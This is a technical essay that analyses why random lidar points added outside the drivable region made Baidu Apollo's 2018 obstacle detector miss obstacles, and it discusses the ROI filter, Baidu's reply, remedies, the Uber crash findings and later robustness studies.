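If the ROI filter had removed every point outside the drivable region before detection began, Zhou and Sun should have found almost no effect from the added points. The network would have received identical input for both frames, so only run-to-run variation could have changed the number of boxes. That variation can't explain much more than 2.7% of pairs, but the count fell in 33.5% of pairs with 1,000 added points.

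So the added points very probably had some influence past the filter. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes the lidar pipeline in enough detail to suggest how this could happen, but not to prove that it did. The best-fitting explanation is an inference from that document and the violation counts.

### What the ROI filter passes on

The filter starts with a high-definition map that represents road surfaces and junctions as polygons. Apollo converts the polygons and the lidar points to one coordinate system centred on the sensor. It then lays a square grid over the area as seen from above and stores one bit per cell, recording whether the cell is inside the drivable region.

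By default, this grid reaches 70 metres from the sensor in each direction, with cells 25 centimetres wide. Its 560 × 560 cells (313,600 in total) take one bit each, or about 39 kilobytes altogether. For every lidar point, Apollo checks whether the point is on the grid, then looks up its cell. This is much faster than comparing more than 100,000 points with the polygons' outlines.

The lookup doesn't use height, so an echo from the asphalt and one from a branch five metres above it fall in the same cell, and both count as inside. Any point more than 70 metres ahead, behind or to the side counts as outside, even if it is on the road.

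The filter returns the indices of the inside points in the original frame and leaves the frame unchanged. For example, if the third, eighth and ninth points are on the road, it returns 3, 8 and 9. According to Apollo's document, the segmentation stage takes a point cloud and these indices as input. A program with both could use only the inside points, or it could use the whole frame for one step and the indices for another.

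### Eight numbers per cell

The segmentation stage has its own grid, which reaches 60 metres from the sensor in each direction. The grid has 512 × 512 cells, each about 23 centimetres wide. Apollo assigns each point to a cell by its horizontal position and ignores points beyond the grid.

With these settings, an echo from the insect 100 metres away, Zhou and Sun's extreme example, would never reach the network, because even the corners of its grid are only about 85 metres from the sensor. If the testers scattered their points evenly over a circle with a radius of 120 metres, a little under a third would have landed on the grid, or about three points in the series with ten and about 310 in the series with 1,000.

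For each cell, Apollo computes eight channel features:

- the maximum height of the points in the cell;
- the intensity of the highest point;
- the mean height;
- the mean intensity;
- the number of points;
- the angle of the cell's centre as seen from the sensor;
- the distance of the cell's centre from the sensor;
- a 1 or 0 for whether the cell is occupied or empty.

The network receives only these numbers, about 2.1 million per frame, and not the points themselves. Most of the numbers describe empty cells. The grid has 262,144 cells, and *Augmented LiDAR Simulator for Autonomous Driving* (2018) puts a typical frame from an HDL-64E at about 102,000 points. Even if every point had its own cell, about 61% of the cells would be empty. The real share must be much higher because lidar points crowd together near the car, so a point at a random position will usually land in an empty cell.

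### Two accounts of which points count

Apollo's document contradicts itself on whether points outside the ROI go into these features. According to the running text, the filtered point cloud "includes only the points inside the ROI", and Apollo feeds this cloud to the segmentation stage. Zhou and Sun relied on this passage.

Further down, a table of settings for the segmentation stage lists use_full_cloud as true by default. With this setting, Apollo computes the channel features from all the points in the original frame. If it is set to false, Apollo uses only the points that passed the filter.

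With that default, a hedge, a wall and a random point in the air above a garden all affect the network's input. The filter would still limit Apollo's reports to obstacles inside the drivable region, but it wouldn't keep points outside the region out of that input.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the online copy of the document has no date and a default in a table can differ from the value in a given release's configuration file. Zhou and Sun quoted the running text that contradicts the table, so that text existed when they wrote, but they didn't mention the table. The value of use_full_cloud in version 2.0, the release current in March 2018, remains unconfirmed. Anyone with that release's code could look it up in cnnseg.conf, the segmentation stage's configuration file, and then check that the program uses that value.

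Two security papers support the running text. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used a laser to plant false points in a lidar's data and tried to make Apollo detect a car that wasn't there. (This is Yimeng Zhou of the University of Michigan, not Zhi Quan Zhou.) They write that the filter removes points off the road and Apollo then computes the features from the remaining points. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) designed solid objects that Apollo would fail to detect. They describe the same order of steps and refer readers to the documentation for version 2.0. Two members of this second team worked at Baidu Research.

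This is evidence against the full-cloud account, especially because the spoofing team analysed Apollo's pre-processing program. But neither team had much reason to test this detail. The spoofing team planted its points on the road, and Cao and colleagues note that the filter doesn't affect such points. The other team's solid objects also had to go undetected on the road. Both attacks could have worked under either setting, so their success doesn't show which one Apollo used.

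Zhou and Sun's violation counts, however, are some of the best evidence that points outside the drivable region did reach the features. The 335 violations they found in 1,000 pairs would be very hard to explain if use_full_cloud were off and the filter worked. Because the account relies on these counts as evidence, they can't also serve as an independent check of it.

### From cell scores to obstacles

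The network is fully convolutional, meaning it applies the same small calculations at every position on the grid. Each calculation multiplies the numbers in a small window of neighbouring cells by weights learned in training, then adds up the results. Apollo's network, like many others, then replaces negative totals with zero.

Apollo's network has three parts. The encoder shrinks the grid step by step, so that each cell of the smaller grid summarises a larger patch of ground. The decoder enlarges the result back to 512 × 512 cells. The last part predicts five kinds of output for every cell:

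- the centre offset, an arrow from the cell towards the centre of the object it belongs to;
- the objectness, the probability that the cell is part of an object;
- the positiveness, a confidence score for the detection;
- the object's height;
- the probabilities of the types vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and unknown.

These scores are for individual cells, so Apollo still has to assemble the cells into obstacles. It follows the arrow from each cell to another and groups linked cells. It also joins neighbouring groups if the cells at their centres touch. By default it includes empty cells in this step, presumably because the laser often hits only the near side of a car and leaves the cells at its centre empty.

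Apollo then applies several thresholds. It drops empty cells and cells with an objectness below 0.5, then discards groups whose average positiveness is below 0.1. It removes points more than half a metre above the predicted height of the object, which would separate a pedestrian from an overhanging branch. Finally, it discards any group with fewer than three points. Cao and colleagues, in the paper on solid objects, state instead that a group needs more than three points and that only points inside the drivable region count.

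A small drop in a cell's score can remove it from the group if the score was already close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 removes the cell, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 does not. Only frames with an obstacle close to a threshold would be at risk, which fits the idea that a minority of fragile frames produced most of the violations.

### What one added point could do

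Assume that use_full_cloud is on and that a single added point, 3 metres above the ground with an intensity of 40, lands in an empty cell beside the road. Assume also that Apollo fills an empty cell with zeros and measures height from the ground. (Its coordinates actually start at the sensor, which shifts the heights but doesn't change the argument.)

| Channel feature | Empty cell | Cell with the added point |
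| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum height | 0 | 3 m |
| Intensity of the highest point | 0 | 40 |
| Mean height | 0 | 3 m |
| Mean intensity | 0 | 40 |
| Number of points | 0 | 1 |
| Occupied | 0 | 1 |
| Angle of the cell's centre | Fixed | No change |
| Distance of the cell's centre | Fixed | No change |

One point changes six of the cell's eight features. It adds about 0.001% to the number of points in the frame, but it makes an empty cell look as if it holds an object 3 metres tall. The features don't record how much of the space below the point is empty, so a lone echo in the air gives the same maximum height as the top of a wall. The point count of 1 and the empty cells around it are the main clues that it isn't a wall.

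The effect is smaller in a cell that already has points, but it can still be considerable. Cao and colleagues give the formulas in their spoofing paper. If n points with a mean height h are in a cell and m more arrive with a mean height h′, the new mean is

(n·h + m·h′) / (n + m).

If a cell holds four points with a mean height of 1 metre, adding one point at 3 metres raises the mean to (4 × 1 + 3)/5 = 1.4 metres. The maximum height rises to 3 metres, and the added point's intensity replaces that of the previous highest point. The network's 23-centimetre cells don't line up with the filter's 25-centimetre cells, so some network cells straddle the edge of the region. A point outside the region could therefore share a cell with a pedestrian's points.

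With a window of 3 × 3 cells, the first calculation then spreads the change to the eight neighbouring cells, and the next spreads it one cell further. Each calculation spreads it further in the encoder, where the cells are larger. Apollo's document doesn't give the number of layers or the size of the windows. If the encoder halved the grid's resolution three times, each of its cells would cover 8 × 8 original cells and be about 1.9 metres across. Two more 3 × 3 calculations at that scale would spread the change across a width of five such cells, or about 9 metres. A point in a garden could then affect the scores for someone standing on the road 4 or 5 metres away.

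A pedestrian about half a metre across touches roughly nine cells of the original grid, and if the pedestrian is far away, only a few of these cells contain laser points. The following table uses hypothetical scores to show a distant pedestrian whom Apollo barely detects and an added point that lowers every objectness score by 0.04.

| Pedestrian's cell | Laser points in the cell | Objectness in source frame | Objectness in follow-up frame |
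| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| B | 2 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| C | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| D | 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

In the source frame, all four cells pass and the group has six points. In the follow-up frame, only cell A passes, which leaves the group with two points. The minimum is three, so Apollo discards the group and does not detect the pedestrian, even though the lidar recorded her exactly as before.

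An added point could just as easily raise the scores, which would do no harm. It could also turn the arrows of two pedestrians walking together so that Apollo merges them into one obstacle. That would lower the obstacle count even though both pedestrians are still detected.

Missed cars are harder to explain this way. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 150 cells, so losing a few of them wouldn't remove it. Yet cars had the highest violation rate, perhaps only because there were more of them, and in one published pair three cars vanished together. The number of added points matters in that case. If 1,000 points are scattered evenly, there is about one for every 45 square metres, so a circle with a radius of 5 metres around a car would contain one or two on average, or fewer if part of the circle is road. Most obstacles would then have at least one added point within 5 metres.

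With ten added points, the chance of one landing within 5 metres of a given obstacle is about 1.7%. If each frame had ten widely spaced obstacles, about 16% of frames would have an added point near one of them. About one in six of those frames would have to lose an obstacle to produce the observed 2.7%. That seems high for a single stray point, though not impossible. Points more than 5 metres from an obstacle may also affect its detection, or some of the 27 violations may have had another cause.

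### Other ways for the count to fall

A few added points might have passed the filter at the edge of the road. The filter works in 25-centimetre cells, but the edge on the map is a line, so some cells lie partly on the road and partly off it. If Zhou and Sun used the map's polygons to decide which points were outside, a point just beyond the line could fall in a cell that the filter marks as inside. This could not have happened if they used the filter's own grid or its indices.

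This can't have happened often. A straight road that crosses the filter's whole grid has two edges with a combined length of 280 metres. A strip 25 centimetres wide along both covers 70 square metres, about 0.16% of the area available for added points. With ten added points, at most 1.6% of frames would have a point in the strip, and the violation rate would reach 1.6% only if every one of those points removed an obstacle. A junction has more edges and would raise this limit, but it still seems very unlikely that nearly every point added at the kerb would make Apollo miss an obstacle.

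Leaks at the edge are harder to rule out with 1,000 points. About four in five frames would have at least one point in the strip, so leaks could produce a 33.5% violation rate if roughly two in five of those frames lost an obstacle. For that to happen, the network would have to be extremely sensitive to one or two points by the kerb. Leaks may have added some violations, but they don't look like the main cause.

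A more serious fault in the filter could have let through points from anywhere. The published results don't rule this out. But points from buildings and trees would probably have come through too, and Apollo would likely have reported obstacles all along the roadside.

The remaining possible explanation is variation between runs. It might explain part of the result at ten points, but not the rise to 33.5%. Only a null run can settle whether it contributes at ten points.

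### The test that would decide it

The simplest test of the full-cloud explanation is to repeat the experiment with the same pairs of frames and use_full_cloud switched off. If the filter works, the network then receives identical features for both frames, and any remaining violations are due to variation between runs. If the violation rate at 1,000 points stays near 33.5%, the explanation is wrong.

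Two tests would help distinguish between the explanations. One would place all the added points beyond the network's 60-metre grid, and the other would place them on the grid but at least a metre from the road.

| Explanation | use_full_cloud off | On, points beyond the network's grid | On, points at least 1 m from the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside points enter the features | Only the null-run rate remains | Only the null-run rate remains | Many violations remain |
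| Points leak through at the road's edge | Many violations remain | Only the null-run rate remains | Only the null-run rate remains |
| Output varies between runs | No change | No change | No change |

The tester could also compare the two sets of channel features instead of the boxes. If any number differs while the setting is off, something has got past the filter. This test would need only a handful of frames, not Zhou and Sun's 6,000 runs.

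No published study appears to report such a rerun. *ADPerf* (2025) tests driving software by adding noise to lidar frames, but it places the noise in strips immediately beside each obstacle and aims to increase the number of detections. When an obstacle is on the road, most of the strip beside it is too, so the points would pass the filter at any setting. The spoofing experiments have the same limitation.

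The package *lidar_apollo_segmentation_tvm_nodes* adapts Apollo's network for Autoware, another open-source driving project. Its documentation says, in nearly the same words as Apollo's running text, that the original network uses a point cloud filtered to points inside the drivable region. The documentation contains no measurements, so it can't count as separate confirmation.

### Coding error or missing lesson

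If use_full_cloud was off and points outside the drivable region still changed the result, Apollo had a coding error, because the software was supposed to exclude those points. A programmer could find and correct the faulty lines, then check that the channel features of the two frames match.

If the setting was on, the program behaved as configured. The description in the running text was then wrong, or at least badly misleading, and Zhou and Sun drew a reasonable conclusion from it. But the detector's code need not have been faulty. The weak point was the network, whose scores for a pedestrian depended on stray points in unrelated places.

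Apollo's developers may have had a good reason to use the full frame. If the network received only the points inside the drivable region, it would have no data beyond the edge of the road, where pedestrians step off the kerb. Points from the surroundings might help it tell a person from the end of a fence. The document doesn't explain the choice, so this is a guess.

Training doesn't automatically teach a network to ignore stray points. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels on the example frames. If those frames seldom contain a lone point in empty air, the weights that link such a point to a nearby pedestrian's score have little effect on the match, whether they end up positive, negative or close to zero. A human driver knows that a speck over a hedge has no bearing on whether someone is on the crossing, but nobody had written that into the program,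 and the training examples may never have required the network to learn it.

Lidar detectors have also learned what a partly hidden car looks like without learning that something has to be hiding it. In a 2020 study of how objects block the laser, Jiachen Sun and colleagues point out that a real car just ahead would return about 2,000 points. In earlier spoofing experiments, Cao and colleagues needed only 60 planted points to make Apollo 2.5 detect a car there. A real car that close would return so few points only if something stood in front of it.

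Training can also reduce a network's dependence on which points are present. *Augmented LiDAR Simulator for Autonomous Driving* trained networks on simulated frames, which had about 117,000 points, compared with about 102,000 in real frames. When it randomly dropped some of the points during training, a standard accuracy score for outlining objects rose by two percentage points. Because the paper removed points and did not add any, the result shows that training with altered frames can help, but not that it would have prevented Apollo's violations.

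The more likely explanation is that the network lacked a property it had never had to learn. This requires only that the setting had the default value listed in Apollo's own table, while a coding error would require a fault that nobody has identified. Baidu's proposal to fine-tune the model with altered training data also fits a problem in the network better than a leak in the filter. The main reason for doubt is the two security teams' description, which would be decisive if they had checked the setting in the March 2018 code.

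The network that Zhou and Sun tested may not have been the one in Baidu's own cars. A note under the table of settings describes the model provided with Apollo as a sample for experiments only. A network trained on more data might or might not have had the same weakness.

One possible remedy is to turn use_full_cloud off. If the filter works, the two frames then have identical features, so outside points can't affect the detections. But if the network was trained on full frames, it would get blank areas where its training data had walls and trees, and it might detect fewer obstacles overall. The other remedy is to retrain the network with stray points in the training examples. The network could still use the surroundings, and the violation rate should fall, but retraining can't guarantee that a new random point will be harmless.

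## The bug report, Baidu's reply and later versions of Apollo

On 10 March 2018, Zhou and Sun filed a bug report, issue #3341, on GitHub, where Baidu publishes Apollo's code. The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg happened on the evening of 18 March. Apollo's perception team replied to the report at 10:25 p.m. Arizona time on 19 March.

Zhou and Sun give the dates of the report and Baidu's reply, and quote two short passages from the reply. There seems to be no independent account of the exchange, so it isn't clear whether Baidu's team reran any frames or looked at the filter before replying.

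The reply went out early on a Tuesday afternoon, Beijing time, about 24 hours after the crash. If the team was working there, it answered on the seventh working day after Saturday 10 March, so the crash isn't needed to explain the timing.

### What Baidu conceded

The first passage is "It might happen". Zhou and Sun treat this as confirmation of the error, which seems a little generous. Baidu's team accepted that added points could make Apollo lose an obstacle, but the quoted words don't show that anyone there had reproduced the result or identified its cause. But these developers knew the code, and could have objected that points outside the drivable region never reach the network, or that the testers had set Apollo up wrongly. Zhou and Sun quote no such objection.

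The second passage is "For cases like that, models can be fine tuned using data augmentation". Fine-tuning means training a network further from its current weights, and data augmentation means adding altered copies of training examples to the training set. This advice is consistent with a weakness in the network, but it could also have been the team's usual answer to any report of a missed obstacle.

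### How retraining on altered frames would work

For this problem, fine-tuning with data augmentation would go roughly as follows:

1. Take a lidar frame in which people have already labelled the obstacles.
2. Add random points outside the drivable region and keep the labels as they are.
3. Run the network on the altered frame and measure how far its scores are from the labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, then repeat with other frames and new random points.

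The labels can stay the same because a stray point above a garden doesn't change where a pedestrian on the road is. MR1 relies on the same judgement. Reusing the labels means the extra training examples take almost no work to produce.

In symbols, ordinary training looks for weights w that minimise the average error

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a frame, yᵢ its labels, f_w(xᵢ) the network's scores and ℓ a measure of the difference. Augmented training minimises

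(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ + rᵢ), yᵢ),

where rᵢ stands for the random points added to frame i. If a weight lets a lone point in a garden lower a pedestrian's score, that weight now increases the error, so training tends to shrink its effect.

The hypothetical pedestrian in the previous section had four cells that scored 0.57, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51 until an added point lowered each score by 0.04. If retraining cut the drop to 0.01, the lowest score would be 0.50, and all four cells would meet Apollo's threshold of 0.5. But Apollo would still miss a fainter pedestrian whose cells all scored 0.505 before the drop. If scores near the threshold are spread evenly, a drop a quarter as large should remove about a quarter as many cells. The violation rate would fall, but it wouldn't reach zero as long as the added points had any effect on the scores.

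MR1 also applies to every frame and every small set of outside points, while training reduces the average error over only the examples used. About three of ten added points would land on the network's grid. Three points can be placed in 200,000 empty cells in more than a quadrillion ways, without counting differences in height and intensity. A network can handle most of these arrangements without seeing them all, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee that it will handle every one.

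Testing also can't prove that retraining has eliminated the violations. If Baidu had retrained the network and found no violations in 1,000 new pairs, the 95% interval for the true rate would still have reached about 0.4%. Lowering the upper end to 0.01% would take around 38,000 pairs with no violations.

Zhou and Sun suggested training the network on their 483 failing frames, which had no labels. Baidu could have used Apollo's output for the source frames as labels, but that would also have trained the network to repeat any mistakes in that output. It would be easier to add new random points to frames that already have labels and keep the 483 failures for testing. Once the network has trained on those failures, they are no longer a fair test of whether it copes with unfamiliar points.

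### Removing outside points before feature extraction

The other remedy, keeping outside points out of the channel features, would enforce MR1 outright. Write R(A) for the points of frame A that lie inside the drivable region. The follow-up frame is A′ = A ∪ P, where every point in P is outside, so

R(A′) = R(A).

If Apollo computes the features only from these points, then O′ = O, apart from run-to-run variation. This is stronger than MR1, and it holds whether 10 or 10,000 points are added, provided that the filter works correctly and uses the same region for both frames.

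Cutting the frame first removes context that the network could use. With the full frame, the network has points from the whole body of a pedestrian with one foot over the kerb, even if only half of them count as being on the road. If Apollo has already cut the frame, the network has to recognise her from that half. An error in the car's estimate of its own position makes this worse, because an error of half a metre moves the edge of the region by two of the filter's cells, about the width of a person.

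Cutting the frame also doesn't remove stray points over the road. Lidar points from snowflakes in front of the car would pass the filter, and the network would be as sensitive to them as before. Retraining could help with these points if the altered frames had stray points both on and off the road.

So removing the outside points is the better way to satisfy MR1. Retraining may be the better way to build a detector, but neither the violation counts nor Baidu's reply is enough to establish that. Testing it would require counting the missed road users in labelled frames under both designs. A developer could also do both by retraining the network on frames from which the filter has already removed the outside points.

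### Whether Baidu published a fix

There is no sign that anyone has published a fix, retrained a model for this purpose, or retested Apollo on Zhou and Sun's frames. Apollo's *Release 11.0* notes, which go back to version 1.0, don't mention points outside the drivable region.

This is only moderate evidence that nothing changed. Release notes list major features, and Baidu could have replaced the network's weights without describing the training data. The notes for versions 5.0 and 5.5 mention an "upgraded perception deep learning model" for complex roads, which might or might not have been trained on noisy frames.

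Version 2.5, the first release after the exchange, was mainly meant to keep a car in its lane on motorways using one front camera and a radar, according to Apollo's *Perception* (2018), dated 19 April. The lidar detector was still in the code, since Cao and colleagues later attacked it in that version.

Later versions of Apollo made Baidu's suggested remedy easier for outsiders to try. Version 6.0 came with a training service for a new lidar detector, and version 9.0 introduced "incremental training", which lets developers improve a ready-made model with a small amount of their own labelled data. A developer worried about stray points could use it to train the model on altered frames. But Baidu's notes for version 9.0 describe the models as for research only and discourage commercial use, so fixes may not carry over between the public code and Baidu's own cars.

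### Which version the experiment tested

Zhou and Sun don't give a version number, but they almost certainly used version 2.0 or development code from the weeks after it. Although their recording has "apollo-1.5" in its file name, they report separate results for cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown obstacles, and Apollo's release notes list these four categories as an addition in version 2.0. Version 2.5 came out after the bug report.

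The result is therefore direct evidence only about the Apollo network and weights of early March 2018. Later releases with the same network may have had the same weakness, but new weights could have reduced or worsened it. The 33.5% figure is less informative about later networks the more their design differs from the 2018 one.

### Later lidar detectors

| Apollo version | Change to lidar detection |
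| --- | --- |
| 2.0 | Four obstacle types added to the segmentation network's output |
| 6.0 | PointPillars detector added |
| 7.0 | Mask-Pillars detector added |
| 8.0 | CenterPoint detector added |
| 9.0 | CenterPoint becomes the default in place of the segmentation network |
| 11.0 | New combined architecture, with no lidar detector named |

Baidu's documents are slightly inconsistent about when the old network stopped being the main detector. Apollo's *Lidar Perception* names PointPillars as the detection algorithm for version 6.0, but the notes for 9.0 describe CenterPoint as replacing CNNSeg, Apollo's name for the segmentation network, as the default. The default may have depended on the set-up. By version 7.0, different sensors had separate configuration files, and a developer could switch detectors by editing one line. The 2018 network may therefore have stayed in use, with old or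 new weights, well after its successors appeared.

PointPillars divides the space around the car into vertical columns, or pillars. The 2018 network received eight fixed numbers per cell, whereas PointPillars learns during training which numbers to compute from the points in each pillar. Mask-Pillars adds an attention module, a part of the network that learns which areas of the grid to emphasise, and an extra training signal that marks the pillars containing obstacles.

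Baidu added the attention module because some obstacles return few points when they are far away or partly hidden, according to Apollo's *Lidar Perception* for version 7.0. These are probably also the obstacles that a detector most easily misses when there are stray points. On KITTI, a public collection of labelled driving scenes, the average accuracy score rose from 60.1 for PointPillars to 62.1 for Mask-Pillars. For the hardest cars it rose from 67.8 to 74.1, but for pedestrians the 3D scores fell by about one point at all three levels of difficulty. The test used ordinary frames, so it doesn't show how either detector would react to added points.

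CenterPoint looks for the centres of objects on a top-down grid, estimates a box around each one, and refines the boxes in a second step. Like both pillar detectors, it still combines information from neighbouring parts of the grid, so a stray point beside the road could affect a nearby pedestrian's score in any of the three, provided Apollo passes that point to the network. Only testing can show whether this happens often enough to matter. Later researchers have tested Apollo's detector with other kinds of noise, including the small random shifts used in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection and Its Impacts*, but those tests don't repeat the 2018 experiment.

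Version 11.0 is aimed at delivery vehicles, street sweepers and campus shuttles. According to its notes, its perception system combines a bird's-eye view with an occupancy network, which estimates which parts of the surrounding space are filled. The system is meant to improve detection of kerbs, barriers and potholes. The notes don't cover the ROI filter.

The filter was still in the code in 2025, however. Ecosyste.ms' *ApolloAuto/apollo issues and pull requests* lists issue #15702 from that year, in which a user reports a fault in the grid that marks the drivable region. Apollo can fill in the grid along the x-axis or the y-axis. The two results should be the same, but the user found that they differed and that the x-axis version contained errors. The expected match is a metamorphic relation, although the report doesn't use the term. The issue was still open, so the fault may not be real,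 and it is not evidence of a similar fault in 2018. If it is real, Apollo could misjudge which points are on the road, and then even a design that removes outside points first could not guarantee that they have no effect on obstacle detection.

Users have also reported missed obstacles in bad weather, as in a May 2024 entry on Apollo's issue list titled "Apollo LiDAR perception model fails to detect obstacles under foggy and rainy conditions". Raindrops create stray echoes, but rain and fog also weaken the echoes from real obstacles, so these misses may have a different cause from the 2018 problem.

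### The segmentation network in Autoware

Autoware, another open-source driving project, adapted Apollo's segmentation network but left out the ROI filter. Its package, *lidar_apollo_segmentation_tvm_nodes*, therefore takes all non-ground points as input, including those off the road. The package's documentation warns that leaving out the filter "may negatively impact performance".

A tester could still apply MR1 to this version, but only on physical grounds, because Baidu's description of the filter no longer applies.

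The package's default settings would change the experiment in two ways. The grid reaches 90 metres in each direction instead of 60, so it would cover about 71% of points scattered over a circle with a radius of 120 metres, compared with just under a third in Apollo. But the settings leave out intensity, so a point in an empty cell would change four features instead of six. The thresholds for accepting an obstacle are the same as Apollo's, including the minimum of three points. Testing the package would provide a useful comparison because there is no doubt about which points reach the network, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

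### What happened in the Uber crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its final report on the Tempe crash eight months after Zhou and Sun's article appeared. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs second by second what Uber's software did.

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her.

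| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
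| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Velodyne was right that its sensor could detect her. The lidar picked her up at about 100 metres, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

The software failed at classification and prediction. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and often predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. It could have predicted that she would cross if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

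A correct prediction could still have helped 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle and the car was about 50 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could increase. Within those limits, a car needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph.

The car was only about 22 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before the impact. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. After that, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, since Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

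The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The Uber crash differed from the Apollo failure. In Zhou and Sun's example, the detector missed a pedestrian after they added ten points. Uber's system detected Herzberg for more than five seconds, but it kept changing her label and predicted her path incorrectly. The NTSB doesn't mention stray lidar points as a factor. The closest parallel in Apollo is when an object's label changes between frames, which its type-smoothing stage is meant to suppress.

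Zhou and Sun conclude that the crash showed that conventional testing is inadequate. The NTSB's findings support the narrower claim that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including its inability to classify someone crossing between junctions and predict their path. A metamorphic relation stating that changing an object's label should not erase its past movement might have exposed this weakness before the crash. The test would need to compare predicted paths, because counting obstacles, as Zhou and Sun did with Apollo, would have found nothing wrong.

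## Other noise experiments on Apollo and other lidar detectors

Later experiments also showed that modest changes to a lidar frame can make Apollo miss obstacles. But they support Zhou and Sun's result only indirectly, because the researchers removed points, moved them, or scattered them over the whole scene, including the road. Some researchers compared a detector's output with its output on the unaltered frame, as Zhou and Sun did, while others compared it with hand-drawn boxes.

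All of these experiments used frames from KITTI, which come from the same model of lidar that Apollo uses.

### Apollo 3.5 with missing and displaced points

Toschi, Sanic and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Perception Module Performance and Robustness in Production-Scale Autonomous Driving System*, ran Apollo 3.5 with one camera and one lidar. They altered the lidar frames by discarding a random 25% of the points, discarding a random 50%, or adding a random error to every point's position. The error had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres along each axis, which moves a point by about 16 centimetres on average.

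Their reference was Apollo's output on the unaltered frame. A box counted as a match if its intersection over union with a reference box was above 0.5. They then calculated the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of matched boxes, FP the number that appear only with the noise, and FN the number that appear only without it. If Apollo reports ten boxes for each frame and eight of them match, F1 is 16/20, or 0.8. Zhou and Sun's count check would pass that pair. But F1 treats a gained box the same as a lost one, so a low score doesn't show that Apollo missed anything.

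The lidar scores appear only in a bar chart with an axis from 0.50 to 0.90. If no bar extends past 0.90, all three alterations noticeably changed Apollo's output.

Combining lidar with the camera reduced the loss. But the camera has a narrower view and a shorter range than lidar, so it can't restore an obstacle it doesn't capture, and lidar noise harmed the combined output more than camera noise did. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that a newer lidar-camera detector still lost 6.7 points of average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, on a corrupted version of the nuScenes driving dataset. Zhou and Sun tested only the lidar stages, so a complete Apollo car might have missed fewer obstacles than their counts suggest.

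Toschi and colleagues also describe Apollo 3.5 as discarding points outside the region of interest before it computes the network's input. They ran Apollo and found that this pre-processing took about half of the lidar segmentation component's running time. Their description is further evidence against the full-cloud explanation, but it concerns a later version. The network's input in that version was an 864 × 864 grid with four numbers per cell, while Apollo's documentation describes a 512 × 512 grid with eight numbers per cell for the older pipeline.

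### Apollo 5.5 and errors within the sensor's specification

Even a properly working lidar makes small errors. The Velodyne manual gives a distance accuracy of 5 centimetres, and KITTI's creators give 2 centimetres for their recordings. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* presents SORBET, a test framework that simulates such errors. Its developers altered 3,769 KITTI frames in 15 ways and ran five detectors on them, including the segmentation network from Apollo 5.5.

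Some alterations moved points by up to 2 centimetres, either throughout the frame or only on labelled obstacles. Another removed one in 10,000 of the points on obstacles, or at most two points a frame. The researchers also removed 60% of each obstacle's points to imitate a change of colour from white to black, and added 67% to imitate the opposite change.

| Detector | Points moved up to 2 cm, whole frame | Up to two points removed | 60% of obstacle points removed | 67% added to obstacles |
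| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointPillars | 9.6% | 0% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 0.1% | 23.5% | 13.2% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 4.9% | 0% | 15.0% | 5.2% |
| TED | 0% | 0% | 9.8% | 1.8% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 6.5% | 2.5% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

The percentages are drops in the number of detected obstacles. TED, the newest of the five, was the most robust, but it detects only cars, which are easier to detect than pedestrians.

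These figures probably overstate how many obstacles vanished. A car counted as detected only if its box overlapped the labelled box with an intersection over union of at least 0.7. In the unaltered frames, the average overlap was between 0.7 and 0.8, so many boxes must have been close to the limit. If the noise lowered a car's overlap from 0.71 to 0.69, the car counted as lost, even though the detector still reported a box around it. That change would not have affected the result of Zhou and Sun's check.

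The two-point result needs more caution. The researchers attribute it to Apollo's averaging of confidence over all the points in a region, which could push a faint obstacle below the threshold when a point disappears. But three detectors didn't change at all. The two that did, PointRCNN and Apollo, are the ones whose results were medians of five runs on identical input, which the researchers used because some detectors gave different results for the same frame. PointRCNN's total varied by four to seven obstacles between runs, while PointPillars gave identical results every time.

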